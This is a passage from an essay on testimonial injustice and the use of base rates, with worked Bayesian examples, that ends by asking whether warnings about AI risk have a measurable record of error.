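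If Enoch and Spectre are right, Gendler has misdescribed the problem. Fairness would constrain how people treat each other and how carefully they inquire, but not belief itself. Someone could then believe what the evidence supports and still treat everyone fairly, though it may take effort.

Suppose Agnes stays 91 percent confident that the man in the tuxedo works at the club, but doesn't take it for granted and carries her ticket to the coat check herself. Nearly everyone in this debate, except probably Moss, could call her rational. They would disagree about whether she has been fair to him, because they disagree about whether she owes him anything in what she privately thinks.

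## What changes when the person judged is a speaker

Franklin told the woman at the Cosmos Club that all the attendants wore uniforms. If she believed him, his reply was better evidence about his job than the racial makeup of the club. If she had also thought that black men were unreliable, she could have ignored his correction for much the same reason that she mistook him for an attendant. People can correct a wrong guess about a stranger by asking the stranger, but only if they give some weight to the answer.

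Group statistics about speakers work like those about jobs. Suppose that 5 percent of the warnings from some class of people have come true, and a new speaker from that class gives a warning. A hearer who knows nothing else should have a credence of 5 percent that it is true. She then looks into his record and finds that it is good. In the past, 60 percent of the people behind true warnings had records like his, compared with 10 percent of those behind false ones, so his record is six times as likely if his warning is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives:

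P(true, given his record) = (0.05 × 6) / (0.05 × 6 + 0.95) = 0.30 / 1.25 = 0.24

She should now think it 24 percent likely that he is right. That is nearly five times her starting figure, but the warning is still probably false. For her to reach even odds, his record would have to be 19 times as likely if the warning were true as if it were false.

### What a class's record measures

A hearer deciding whether to believe a statement has to judge both how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the statement is regardless of who makes it. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, traces this distinction back at least to David Hume, who cited a Roman proverb that some stories would be incredible even from Cato, a man famous for his honesty. In the story of the pilot, his 80 percent test score measured his reliability, and the rarity of Cambodian jets made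 his statement less plausible.

The 5 percent figure mixes the two. Suppose 100 of 100,000 dams will fail. Engineers warn about 90 of those and also about 1,710 sound ones, so only 90 of their 1,800 warnings, or 5 percent, come true. If 5 percent of a city's restaurants close each year, people who pick restaurants at random and predict that each will close within a year will also be right 5 percent of the time.

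The engineers are very good at judging dams, because a dam they warn about has a 5 percent chance of failing, compared with 0.1 percent for dams in general. The restaurant critics' warnings are useless, because a restaurant they warn about is as likely to close as any other. If the engineers judged old roofs as accurately as they judge dams, and half of old roofs leaked, 98 percent of their warnings about leaks would be correct.

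So a hearer who knows that only 5 percent of a class's warnings come true can't tell from this whether its members are careless or looking for something rare. She may also be tempted to lower her credence below 5 percent because dams hardly ever fail. That would be another case of what Puddifoot calls double book-keeping, because the 5 percent already reflects how rarely dams fail.

### Prejudice and credibility

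A hearer can make all these mistakes without wronging anybody. Most philosophers now start from Fricker's (2007) account, in *Testimonial Injustice*, of how making such a mistake differs from wronging the speaker. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a white woman, Mayella Ewell, accuses Tom Robinson, a black man, of rape. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left hand, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker thinks the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has affected their judgment.

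Robinson suffers a *credibility deficit*, meaning that his hearers give him less credibility than the evidence supports. When prejudice causes the deficit, Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice*. The central case involves *identity prejudice*, which is directed at people for some feature of their social identity, such as race or gender. For Fricker, a prejudice is a judgment that resists counter-evidence. McWilliams notes in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that in the kind of stereotype Fricker has in mind, this resistance comes from an "ethically bad affective investment," such as contempt or a wish to feel superior.

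Other deficits are just mistakes. Fricker imagines a philosopher who specializes in ethics and looks up a man she is about to meet. His name appears under medical sciences, so she takes him for a doctor and gives little weight to his opinions on moral theory. In fact he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker thinks the philosopher does him no testimonial injustice, even if her search was hopelessly careless.

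Fricker also distinguishes *systematic* from *incidental* testimonial injustice. Robinson faces racial prejudice at work, in the courts and everywhere else, so the injustice he suffers is systematic. For an incidental case, she imagines science journal referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method. Authors who use that method get less credibility than they deserve, but the prejudice doesn't affect how landlords or the police treat them. In another of her examples, scientists at a conference regard philosophers of science as out of touch. This prejudice is against a kind of person, but it hardly matters outside the conference.

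Fricker acknowledges that even an incidental injustice may ruin someone's life, for example if the referees' prejudice keeps an author from publishing the work she has built her life around. Fricker treats systematic cases as central because they reveal more about the wider pattern of injustice in a society. A prejudice against people with certain political convictions could be either incidental or systematic, depending on how much of their lives it affects.

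### When the stereotype is accurate

Fricker says that using a stereotype may be "entirely proper." Hearers often have to decide quickly whether to believe a stranger, and she thinks they need generalizations about social groups to do it.

Suppose that a government gave one ethnic group bad schools for decades. Members of this group now answer yes-or-no questions about tax law correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for everyone else. Nora asks two strangers such a question, one from each group, and they disagree. She knows the figures and the reason for the gap, and she would disregard the figures if either person mentioned being an accountant. If she starts with no view of her own, she should think it 73 percent likely that the better-schooled person is right.

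By Fricker's definition, Nora commits no testimonial injustice, because she isn't resisting any evidence and gives neither speaker less credibility than the evidence supports. But if she is committed to equality, she still faces Gendler's dilemma. She is more likely to get her taxes wrong if she ignores the figures, but using them means taking one person less seriously because of his ethnic group.

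Fricker's account therefore doesn't solve Gendler's problem. Gendler asked whether a hearer can wrong a speaker by doing what the evidence supports. Fricker says the hearer's "obvious" obligation is to match a speaker's credibility to the evidence that he is telling the truth. If that is all a hearer owes, her account assumes that the answer to Gendler's question is no.

Sanford Goldberg thinks it can. As McWilliams explains his argument, racism or sexism in a society can distort people's evidence in ways they can't detect. A hearer may then reasonably doubt a speaker and still wrong her. Nora's figures are accurate, so his argument doesn't apply directly to her. But it suggests that a hearer can wrong a speaker by passing on an injustice that others committed, and Nora may be doing that too. The man at the bus stop has already had a worse education, and people now take his word less seriously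 because of it.

Still, Nora could address this fairly easily by asking both men how they know. An answer such as "I filled in that form last week" would probably be better evidence than either man's ethnic group, and the question would give the man from the worse schools a chance to show what he knows.

### How credibility is divided

Fricker's rule also applies to each speaker separately. Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues that a hearer can follow it perfectly and still commit a testimonial injustice. She imagines male scientists who correctly judge their female colleagues to be reliable but never accept what the women report, because the men think even more highly of themselves.

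A numerical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a man and a woman on the team are each right 80 percent of the time about some yes-or-no question, and they disagree. If he started with no view on the question, he should now think they are equally likely to be right. But if he thinks he is right 95 percent of the time, he will be 83 percent confident that she is wrong. Her report has then lost most of its effect on his view, even though he rated her at 80 percent, as the evidence requires.

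Lackey finds the same problem when hearers overrate somebody other than the speaker. In 1996 an American court convicted Audrey Edmunds of reckless homicide over the death of a baby she had been looking after. The prosecution had no eyewitness and relied on medical experts who said that three symptoms in the baby's head could only have come from shaking. Research from 2001 onwards showed that the symptoms can have other causes, including infection. Lackey thinks that in many such cases jurors gave the experts so much credibility that nothing the defendant said could have mattered, even if the jurors didn't have a low opinion of the defendant.

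Fricker argued that credibility, unlike wealth, doesn't have to be shared out, because one person can usually have more of it without anyone else having less. Lackey replies that giving one person more credibility does sometimes mean giving another less. If a woman says that a man raped her and he says that they had consensual sex on several occasions, a hearer can't explain the conflict as an innocent mistake, so believing one of them means thinking that the other is lying.

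She also thinks hearers are responsible for evidence they should have had. A man who refuses to read his female colleagues' work may have no evidence that it is good, but that doesn't excuse his low opinion of it. Her "Wide Norm" combines the two points. Under it, hearers should match the credibility they give each member of a conversation or community, including themselves, to the evidence they have and the evidence they should have, and then believe or disbelieve each member accordingly.

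Nora could satisfy this norm and still trust one stranger more than the other. Her figures are accurate for both groups, and Lackey doesn't tell hearers to ignore accurate evidence. But the norm does make it harder to use a group statistic selectively. Someone who trusts a warning less because people who give such warnings have a poor record should also check the record of those who said everything would be fine. If Nora had looked up only one group's score, the figure would have been accurate, but she wouldn't have known how to use it.

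### Doubting what someone says

The jurors in Alabama also found Robinson's story hard to believe for reasons that had little to do with his honesty. He said he did chores for Mayella Ewell without pay because he felt sorry for her, and that she kissed him. White people in the town thought black men didn't behave that way. Lowe points out that Ewell claimed she offered Robinson a nickel for the work, a lie that had no bearing on who beat her but made her story sound more normal to the jury.

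Lowe calls this *content prejudice*, a prejudice against what someone says rather than against the person who says it. He builds on work by Emmalon Davis and by Robin Dembroff and Dennis Whitcomb, who take an example from *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. When Dorian says that the actress he loves is a genius, Lord Henry replies that "no woman is a genius." Lord Henry has nothing against Dorian as a speaker, but his sexism leads him to think that what Dorian says can't be true.

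Lowe imagines a juror who has got rid of every prejudice about whether black people tell the truth but has kept his other beliefs about them. He would still find Robinson's story absurd and vote to convict. So Fricker's remedy of having hearers correct their prejudices about speakers would often fail to save the speaker.

However, as Lowe says, doubting an improbable claim is not in itself unjust. If a neighbor tells you that she has won the lottery, you can reasonably wonder whether she misread the ticket, but you would believe her once you had checked the numbers. Lord Henry, by contrast, would probably explain away any woman of genius he met. It helps to ask where the hearer's low estimate came from and what would change it, though the answers don't settle every case. If a hearer picked up her low estimate from the people around her and never thought about it, Lackey would say it matters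 whether she should have looked for better evidence.

Philosophers also disagree about how far content prejudice extends. In the passage that McWilliams quotes, Davis limits it to "social identity-coded content," or roughly, claims that people associate with a social group. Lowe's wider version includes the case of a poor person whose complaint about wages sounds absurd to someone convinced that markets give people what they deserve. On that version, a hearer could also show content prejudice by dismissing a claim about technology or the economy and resisting evidence for it.

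Lowe adds that prejudice against a claim tends to turn into prejudice against the people who make it, because people who often say implausible things come to seem unreliable. This can happen even when the hearer reasons well. Suppose a hearer thinks it equally likely that a stranger is a good judge, who is right 90 percent of the time, or someone who only guesses. The stranger asserts something that the hearer considers 10 percent likely. A good judge would assert it 18 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10), and a guesser 50 percent of the time. The hearer should therefore lower her credence that the stranger is a good judge:

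P(good judge, given the assertion) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 0.26

After three separate claims of this kind, it would be 4 percent, even though the hearer has never found out whether any of them was true. She has learned something about the stranger if the 10 percent was a fair estimate. But if it came from prejudice, and the claims were really as likely to be true as false, his claims gave her no reason to think less of him.

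Some classes are defined by what their members say, such as the class of people who report seeing ghosts. A hearer who has already taken into account how unlikely ghosts are has no reason to lower her credence again just because the speaker is "one of those people who see ghosts," since she knew that as soon as he spoke. She would learn something new from his membership only if people in the class also had a record on other subjects, or shared some other trait that affected their judgment.

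### Seventy cases out of a hundred

In the cases so far, a fair-minded hearer has known which mistake to worry about. *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty* (Babic and Johnson King 2023) describes a case in which she may not know. You teach at an American university, and a student tells you that another student sexually assaulted her. At a recent training session on Title IX, the federal law under which universities handle such complaints, you learned that of 100 sexual assault cases reported at colleges in your state last year, 70 ended with the university disciplining the accused. What should you think about the accusation?

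It would be terrible to believe a false accusation or to doubt a true one. Babic and Johnson King call the principles behind these worries the Benefit of the Doubt Norm and the Victim Deference Norm. Suspending judgment doesn't avoid the problem, because the student has asked you to believe her and you would be declining. Moss's advice to keep in mind that the accused may be an exception to the statistics doesn't help either. In the Cosmos Club case that advice protected the only person at risk, but here it protects the accused and not the student.

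They extend their earlier model, in which a moral attitude to error works like a number of imaginary observations. Suppose that your attitude is worth *a* imaginary cases in which the accused was guilty and *b* in which he was innocent. If you assume for now that universities disciplined all and only the guilty, your credence that this student is guilty will be

P(guilty) = (a + 70) / (a + b + 100)

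Someone who is more worried about condemning an innocent person might have 10 imaginary guilty cases and 20 innocent ones. Her credence would be 80 out of 130, or about 61.5 percent. Most people aren't certain how to weigh the two norms, so Babic and Johnson King let the person be uncertain about *a* and *b* as well. In one version, she thinks 10 and 20 are the most likely values but either could easily be off by three or so. In another, she thinks they could easily be off by ten.

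| How sure she is about weighing the two norms | Credence that the accused is guilty |
|---|---|
| Certain | about 61% |
| Somewhat unsure | 64% |
| Very unsure | 68% |
| Figures from the training session alone | 70% |

The less sure she is about the moral question, the closer she ends up to the raw statistic. The jerk from the earlier paper, who cares equally about both kinds of error, would also end up very near 70 percent. Babic and Johnson King conclude that a person who can't rule out even outlandish views about the two norms will behave much like the jerk. They call this *moral spinelessness* and recommend at least some willingness to take a stand.

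That recommendation is less helpful than it sounds, because taking a stand improves a person's credence morally only if she takes the right one, and she can't use the model to work out which one that is. In this example, the very unsure person believes the student more than the certain person does. If the Victim Deference Norm is in fact the more important norm, her uncertainty has brought her closer to the right attitude.

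Distrust of the figures has the opposite effect. In Babic and Johnson King's example, someone suspects that about 10 percent of the disciplined students were innocent and about 30 percent of the others were guilty, and her credence falls from 64 to 55 percent. These errors alone can't explain the fall, since they would raise the number of guilty students from 70 to 72 out of 100. They attribute the fall to her prior, which favors innocence and counts for more when she trusts the data less.

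The model also leaves out most of what the student says. The 70 percent is a rate for reports in general, and she has given a particular one. The two philosophers acknowledge that her testimony may be the only weighty evidence, depending on details such as whether other students support it. Suppose her account is six times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. Someone who started between 61 and 62 percent would then be at 91 percent, and someone who started at 68 would be at 93. Their disagreement about the moral norms would hardly matter, and it would matter less whether morality should affect credences at all, which Goodsell and Hawthorne deny. A professor who wants to do right by both students would probably do better to listen carefully than to work out the exact weight of each norm.

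### Doubts about one's own judgment

A hearer can use evidence like this only if she can judge it, and people may be bad at judging one another. *Bias and interpersonal skepticism* (Pasnau 2020) begins with Jennifer Saul's argument that implicit bias is so widespread that we have reason to distrust our judgment of a claim whenever we can recognize the social group of the person making it. Pasnau finds this persuasive, but he builds his case on a milder version for readers who doubt some of the research.

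In the milder version, our judgments of other people are only roughly right. An admissions committee ranking the best 20 of 200 candidates can tell the strongest from the weakest. It has much less reason to trust its judgment about who should be twentieth and who twenty-first, though a place may depend on it. Pasnau compares this to landing a rocket on Mars, where a tiny error in the calculation matters.

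He thinks the problem goes well beyond race and gender. We have many entrenched attitudes toward other people's judgment and our own, and he calls the epistemic standing of these attitudes "quite dubious." He sees the injustices Fricker describes as an especially nasty case of a general difficulty, which is that we need other people in order to know things but see them through biases we don't know how to correct.

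This is a good reason to distrust a vague impression that a group has poor judgment, particularly if the impression makes it easier to keep one's existing beliefs. It is a much weaker objection to a counted record, like the engineers' 90 correct warnings out of 1,800. Bias can still affect decisions about which warnings to count and what makes one correct, but other people can check those decisions.

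A hearer who realizes that she has no good reason to think a speaker foolish should become less sure of her opinion and more interested in evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as his arguments. Her realization doesn't give her a reason to think him wise.

### Listening without believing

The woman at the Cosmos Club made her guess without hearing the person she judged say anything. A hearer can listen to everything a speaker says, take it seriously, and still think it unlikely to be true. Pasnau quotes the French writer Marie de Gournay, who in 1595 envied men "the credit to have what you say believed, or at least listened to." When she spoke, men answered with a smile, a nod or a joke that amounted to "It's a woman speaking." She wanted them to believe her, but she could also complain that they hadn't listened.

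Listening, in this sense, means that what the speaker says can change the hearer's mind. Politely letting him finish is not enough. If the hearer in the first example had considered only the speaker's class, she would have put the chance that he was right at 5 percent. His record raised it to 24 percent. If he also gave reasons that were independent of his record and six times as likely to come from someone who was right as from someone who was wrong, she should raise it to 65 percent.

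A low credence can also justify acting on a warning. Suppose that inspecting a dam would cost a thousandth as much as its failure and would certainly prevent that failure. The inspection is then worth paying for at any credence above 0.1 percent. An official who thinks the engineer is only 5 percent likely to be right should send the inspectors, and the engineer would then have little to complain about.

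Some philosophers would say that the hearer still owes the speaker more. Berislav Marušić and Stephen White, whose view Babic and Johnson King discuss, argue that people who tell us something are entitled to our trust. If we believe them only as far as the evidence shows they are reliable, we treat them like any other source of information, and not as people. Similarly, according to McWilliams, Fricker thinks the basic harm of testimonial injustice is to treat a person who could inform us as an object from which we might extract information, the way we read the time from a clock.

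A hearer can give a speaker's claim a low credence without treating him like a clock, as an instrument that is only reliable or unreliable. If she asks for his reasons and argues with them, she treats him as a fellow inquirer, even if she ends up disagreeing. She treats him much more like a clock if she believes him without listening because people in his group are usually right.

Lackey's male scientists are a harder case. They might listen politely to their female colleagues and rate them as reliable, but still reject their reports out of an unearned confidence in themselves. So listening well isn't enough, because it also matters how the hearer arrived at her low credence.

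What the speaker is asking for also matters. The student in the Title IX case is describing something that happened to her, perhaps with no other witness, and she needs the professor to believe her. "I listened carefully and I think it's 61 percent likely" would be a dreadful thing to say to her, even if it were a fair estimate. An engineer who warns about a dam is making a claim about something other people can examine. She may be upset if the officials don't believe her, but she mainly needs them to read her report and send someone to look. If they do, and their low credence comes from a sound record and not from prejudice, it is hard to see what else they owe her.

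## Whether AI risk warners have a known rate of error

Somebody had counted the dam engineers' warnings and found that 90 out of 1,800 were true. Gendler's dilemma requires a figure like that, because a hearer can't neglect a base rate unless there is an accurate one. Nobody seems to have made such a count for AI risk warners, but many people talk as if the result were obvious. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in late 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that "everything from trains to electricity" had once seemed like the end of the world. Kevin Roose, the Times columnist who moderated the discussion, said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world."

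Guo was exaggerating. Some Victorian doctors thought that train travel might drive passengers insane, which is much less serious than the end of the world. A better version of her argument would use predictions of the end of the world itself, which people have made for thousands of years. Their reasons often persuaded intelligent people, who usually had some explanation of why earlier predictions had failed and this one would not. Every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. So when intelligent people find a case for doom convincing, that is weak evidence that it is true, and a hearer who can't judge the technical arguments about AI should rely on the record of past predictions.

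This argument doesn't depend on the warners lying or on finding a flaw in what they say. Someone could accept it even if she had lost every debate with them.

### A hundred failures and the next case

Suppose a hearer has a list of 100 such warnings, all false. She shouldn't conclude that the next one has no chance of being true, since even a class of warnings that is occasionally right could produce a long run of failures. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, then

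P(it happens in the next case) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no true warnings in 100, the next has a probability of 1/102, or about 1 percent.

Laplace treated every possible success rate, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely at first, then gave more weight to the rates that fit the record better. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases, one true and one false, much like the imaginary women in Babic and Johnson King's model. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a survey of base rates that might apply to advanced AI, Freitas-Groff starts with half an imaginary case of each kind when he considers past inventions. For the list of 100 warnings, that would give 0.5/101, or about 0.5 percent. The true rate could be higher. If 3 percent of such warnings were true, 100 in a row would still fail about 5 percent of the time.

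The rule is valid only if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that before the hearer learns how they turned out, she has no reason to treat any of them differently, so their order makes no difference to her probabilities. Draws from a well-shaken urn are exchangeable, but trucks crossing a bridge may not be. If 100 ten-ton trucks have crossed safely, the rule gives about a 1 percent chance that the next truck will bring the bridge down, but a person who can see that it weighs 60 tons should ignore that figure. Laplace used his rule to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who knew why it rises should be far more confident.

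AI risk warners think AI is different from earlier technologies because none of those could outthink the people trying to control it. A skeptic can reply that the followers of failed prophets also thought their case was different. That reply is strong if the supposed difference is only a feeling of conviction, but weaker if outsiders can check the difference.

In 2008, for example, a lawsuit in Hawaii tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, on the ground that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the possibility and broadly agreed that there was no danger. AI experts have reached no similar agreement about AI, with Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other. Someone who knows this has a reason not to group Hinton's warning with the lawsuit when estimating how often such warnings are wrong, though the disagreement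 doesn't show that Hinton is right.

### Which warnings belong on the list

The hearer also has to decide which past warnings to count. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* with invented figures. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Should an Englishman with tuberculosis go there? Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every individual belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use.

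A warning about AI could belong with any of these:

- Religious prophecies. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, and the broadcaster Harold Camping announced that Judgment Day would be May 21, 2011. Prophecies of this kind have a perfect record of failure.
- Alarms about resources and population. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and famines killed far fewer. But people who warned in the 1980s that fleets were catching too many cod off Newfoundland were right, and the fishery collapsed in 1992.
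- Alarms about technologies. The doctors who feared railway madness were wrong. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, was right.
- Specialists' warnings about their own field. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and later measurements supported them. Two years later, American flu experts warned of an epidemic that never came.
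- Forecasts about AI. These have a short record, mostly about test scores and revenue.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable figures. That advice is little help here, because none of the warnings by AI researchers that AI will cause human extinction has come true, and most have no date that has passed. Religious prophecy has the most settled cases but the least in common with computer science. An error rate for prophets could be accurate and still not be projectable, in Munton's sense, to Hinton.

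The choice of class can matter more than the evidence about the speaker. The table varies only the class rate. It keeps the evidence from the earlier calculation for speakers, a record that is six times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false.

| Share of the class's warnings that came true | Credence after considering the speaker's record |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 40% |
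| 30% | 72% |

Two hearers could agree about everything that distinguishes this speaker from other people and still have credences of 6 and 72 percent, because one compares him with prophets and the other with, say, specialists. To reach 72 percent while still comparing him with prophets, the first hearer would need further evidence about 42 times as likely if the speaker is right as if he is wrong. But nobody has measured any of the rates in the left-hand column for AI risk warners.

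### Coffee and tennis

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks many people who appeal to past false alarms never choose a reference class. Somebody online argued that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. Alexander calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and spends an essay trying to find a good version of it. He says the argument as it stands is no better than arguing that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

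The coffee example may be meant to remind hearers of many other groundless panics. That reminder helps only if groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline once were, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this. The example would be slight evidence if the speaker had picked it at random from all past worries. But if the speaker went looking for a false alarm, the hearer learns only that there has been at least one, which she already knew.

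Alexander is right about single examples, but his neglected dangers don't quite answer a claim about people who give warnings. Someone who hears a warning needs to know how many such warnings came true, not how many dangers people ignored. Tobacco improves the warners' record because some doctors did warn about it, but a disaster that nobody predicted doesn't.

Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander liked this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, until he noticed that it was the coffee argument in reverse. Kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and some coffeehouses did, so the coffee case isn't a clear false alarm.

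People tend to choose the reference classes that suit their side. One side brings up prophets, the other brings up Molina and Rowland, and neither has a reason to stop. Critics call this *reference class tennis* and conclude that base rates don't help with a question like AI risk. Freitas-Groff finds the complaint informative but not very damaging. Some classes fit better than others, and a range of estimates can still indicate what is reasonable. Comparing classes also shows what a person has to believe to reach an extreme answer.

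His classes include asteroids and other known threats, earlier inventions, and the effect of newly capable species on existing ones. They give starting probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. People who think mainly about what humans did to other animals will start near the top of that range.

A range that wide can't settle much. It does suggest that nobody should start at zero or at Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent, though an argument might lead someone to either. Refusing to use any base rate would be no better, because the hearer would still have to start somewhere, probably with a hunch based on comparisons she hadn't examined. However, Freitas-Groff's figures are about extinction, so they correspond to the 0.1 percent of dams that fail. They don't show how often people who predict extinction are right, which would correspond to the 5 percent of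 engineers' warnings that come true.

### What a count would miss

If the hearer picks a class of extinction warnings and counts how many came true, she will always get zero, because nobody would be left to record a true one. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face 100 extinction warnings, one after another, and each warning has a 3 percent chance of being true. About 48 planets survive. Historians on every surviving planet have a list of 100 false alarms, so by Laplace's rule they give the next warning a 1 percent chance of being true, when the real chance is 3 percent.

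The list may still have some value. Suppose there are another 1,000 planets where each warning has only a 0.1 percent chance of being true. About 905 of those survive. So if someone knows only that she lives on one of the surviving planets, it is 95 percent likely to be one of the safer ones. Some philosophers deny that she can reason like this, since she could never have observed anything except survival. But John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that she can. A prisoner who finds that fifty marksmen have all missed him shouldn't dismiss the fact just because he wouldn't otherwise be alive to notice it. In any case, the problem affects only warnings of total extinction, since wars, plagues and famines leave witnesses.

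Other warnings don't come true because people act on them. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would break down on January 1, 2000, because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs, little went wrong, and people now cite the "Y2K bug" as an example of pointless panic. If a warning says something will happen unless people act, and it doesn't happen, that counts against the warner only if people didn't act. Coxon's definition of a doomer includes the same "unless" condition.

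The defense that a warning led people to prevent the harm can become an excuse for every failed warning, so a warner who uses it should have evidence that the action made a difference. Skeptics about Y2K point out that some countries did much less to prepare and also had little trouble. With the ozone layer, chemists could measure both the damage and the effect of banning the gases that caused it.

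Most AI warnings also cover periods that haven't ended. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, which nobody can call false before 2043. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade runs until 2036, and even if nothing happens by then, that will be only weak evidence against it. Suppose a hearer thinks Hubinger's 10 percent and a skeptic's 0.1 percent are equally likely to be right. If nothing happens by 2036, Hubinger will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the skeptic 99.9 percent. The hearer should then be about 53 percent confident that the skeptic's figure was right, up from 50.

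It would be a mistake to count Hubinger's warning as a failure in 2036 just because the disaster had not happened. A perfectly accurate forecaster who gave each of ten unrelated disasters a 10 percent chance would expect nine of them not to happen.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Researchers have tried to count false alarms about more ordinary dangers. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, examined 88 alleged cases of regulators overreacting, mostly to chemicals, foods and medical products. An earlier volume had described only dangers that governments had ignored. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable.

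Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and there was later "high confidence," meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk wasn't real. Only four cases qualified. Their full list divides up like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Cell phones |
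| No regulation followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88 is about 5 percent, but that isn't an error rate for people who raise alarms, because it leaves out some false alarms. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Vaccination rates in Britain fell, and large studies then found no link. Most people would call that a false alarm, but it doesn't count as one here because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases may also include many more false alarms.

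Hansen and Tickner's standard for calling a risk real is also open to dispute. An earlier version of their analysis appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that its criteria could classify nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as proof of a cause. The 28 risks that Hansen and Tickner classify as real include the flavoring MSG, which food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

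Hansen and Tickner's review is better evidence about the people who allege false alarms. By their reckoning, almost a third of the critics' own examples were real dangers, including secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. Even if Cox is right about half of those, the critics were too quick to call warnings false.

One of the four false positives involved specialists warning about their own field. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Government experts had several theories that predicted an epidemic. They also had a base rate, since every earlier new strain had caused an epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the program ended, but the epidemic never came, and the program caused some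 deaths.

The experts were wrong, but Hansen and Tickner don't think they were obviously unreasonable, given how many people a real epidemic might have killed. The case also shows that a small reference class can mislead. The experts believed that new strains always cause epidemics because every earlier one on record had, but the next strain didn't.

### How AI forecasters have done

Forecasts about AI are more direct evidence, although few of them concern catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on short-term questions. They predicted near-term events and estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. If worried people generally had worse judgment, one might expect them to do worse on the near-term questions.

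By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the correlations between near-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This gives a listener no reason to trust the worried participants less, or more, than the others. But it doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good judges of distant dangers, because someone can be good at predicting next year's energy prices and bad at predicting long-term risks. The 38 questions also weren't a demanding test of insight, since individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change.

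The questions about AI gave a clearer result. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance, and superforecasters, who were generally less worried about AI, 2.3 percent. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three other tests. Under Lackey's norm, a hearer would check the record of reassuring people as well as alarming ones, and on these few questions the more reassuring group did worse.

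A survey of mostly worried people comes closer to measuring warners as a class. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who forecast the year ahead. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts were often close to the actual outcomes.

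| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 = human expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
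| Americans who call computers and technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated the software score and public concern, and underestimated most of the rest. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30 percent, and OpenAI did raise it. So on the question closest to a catastrophe, the group erred, if anything, toward too little alarm.

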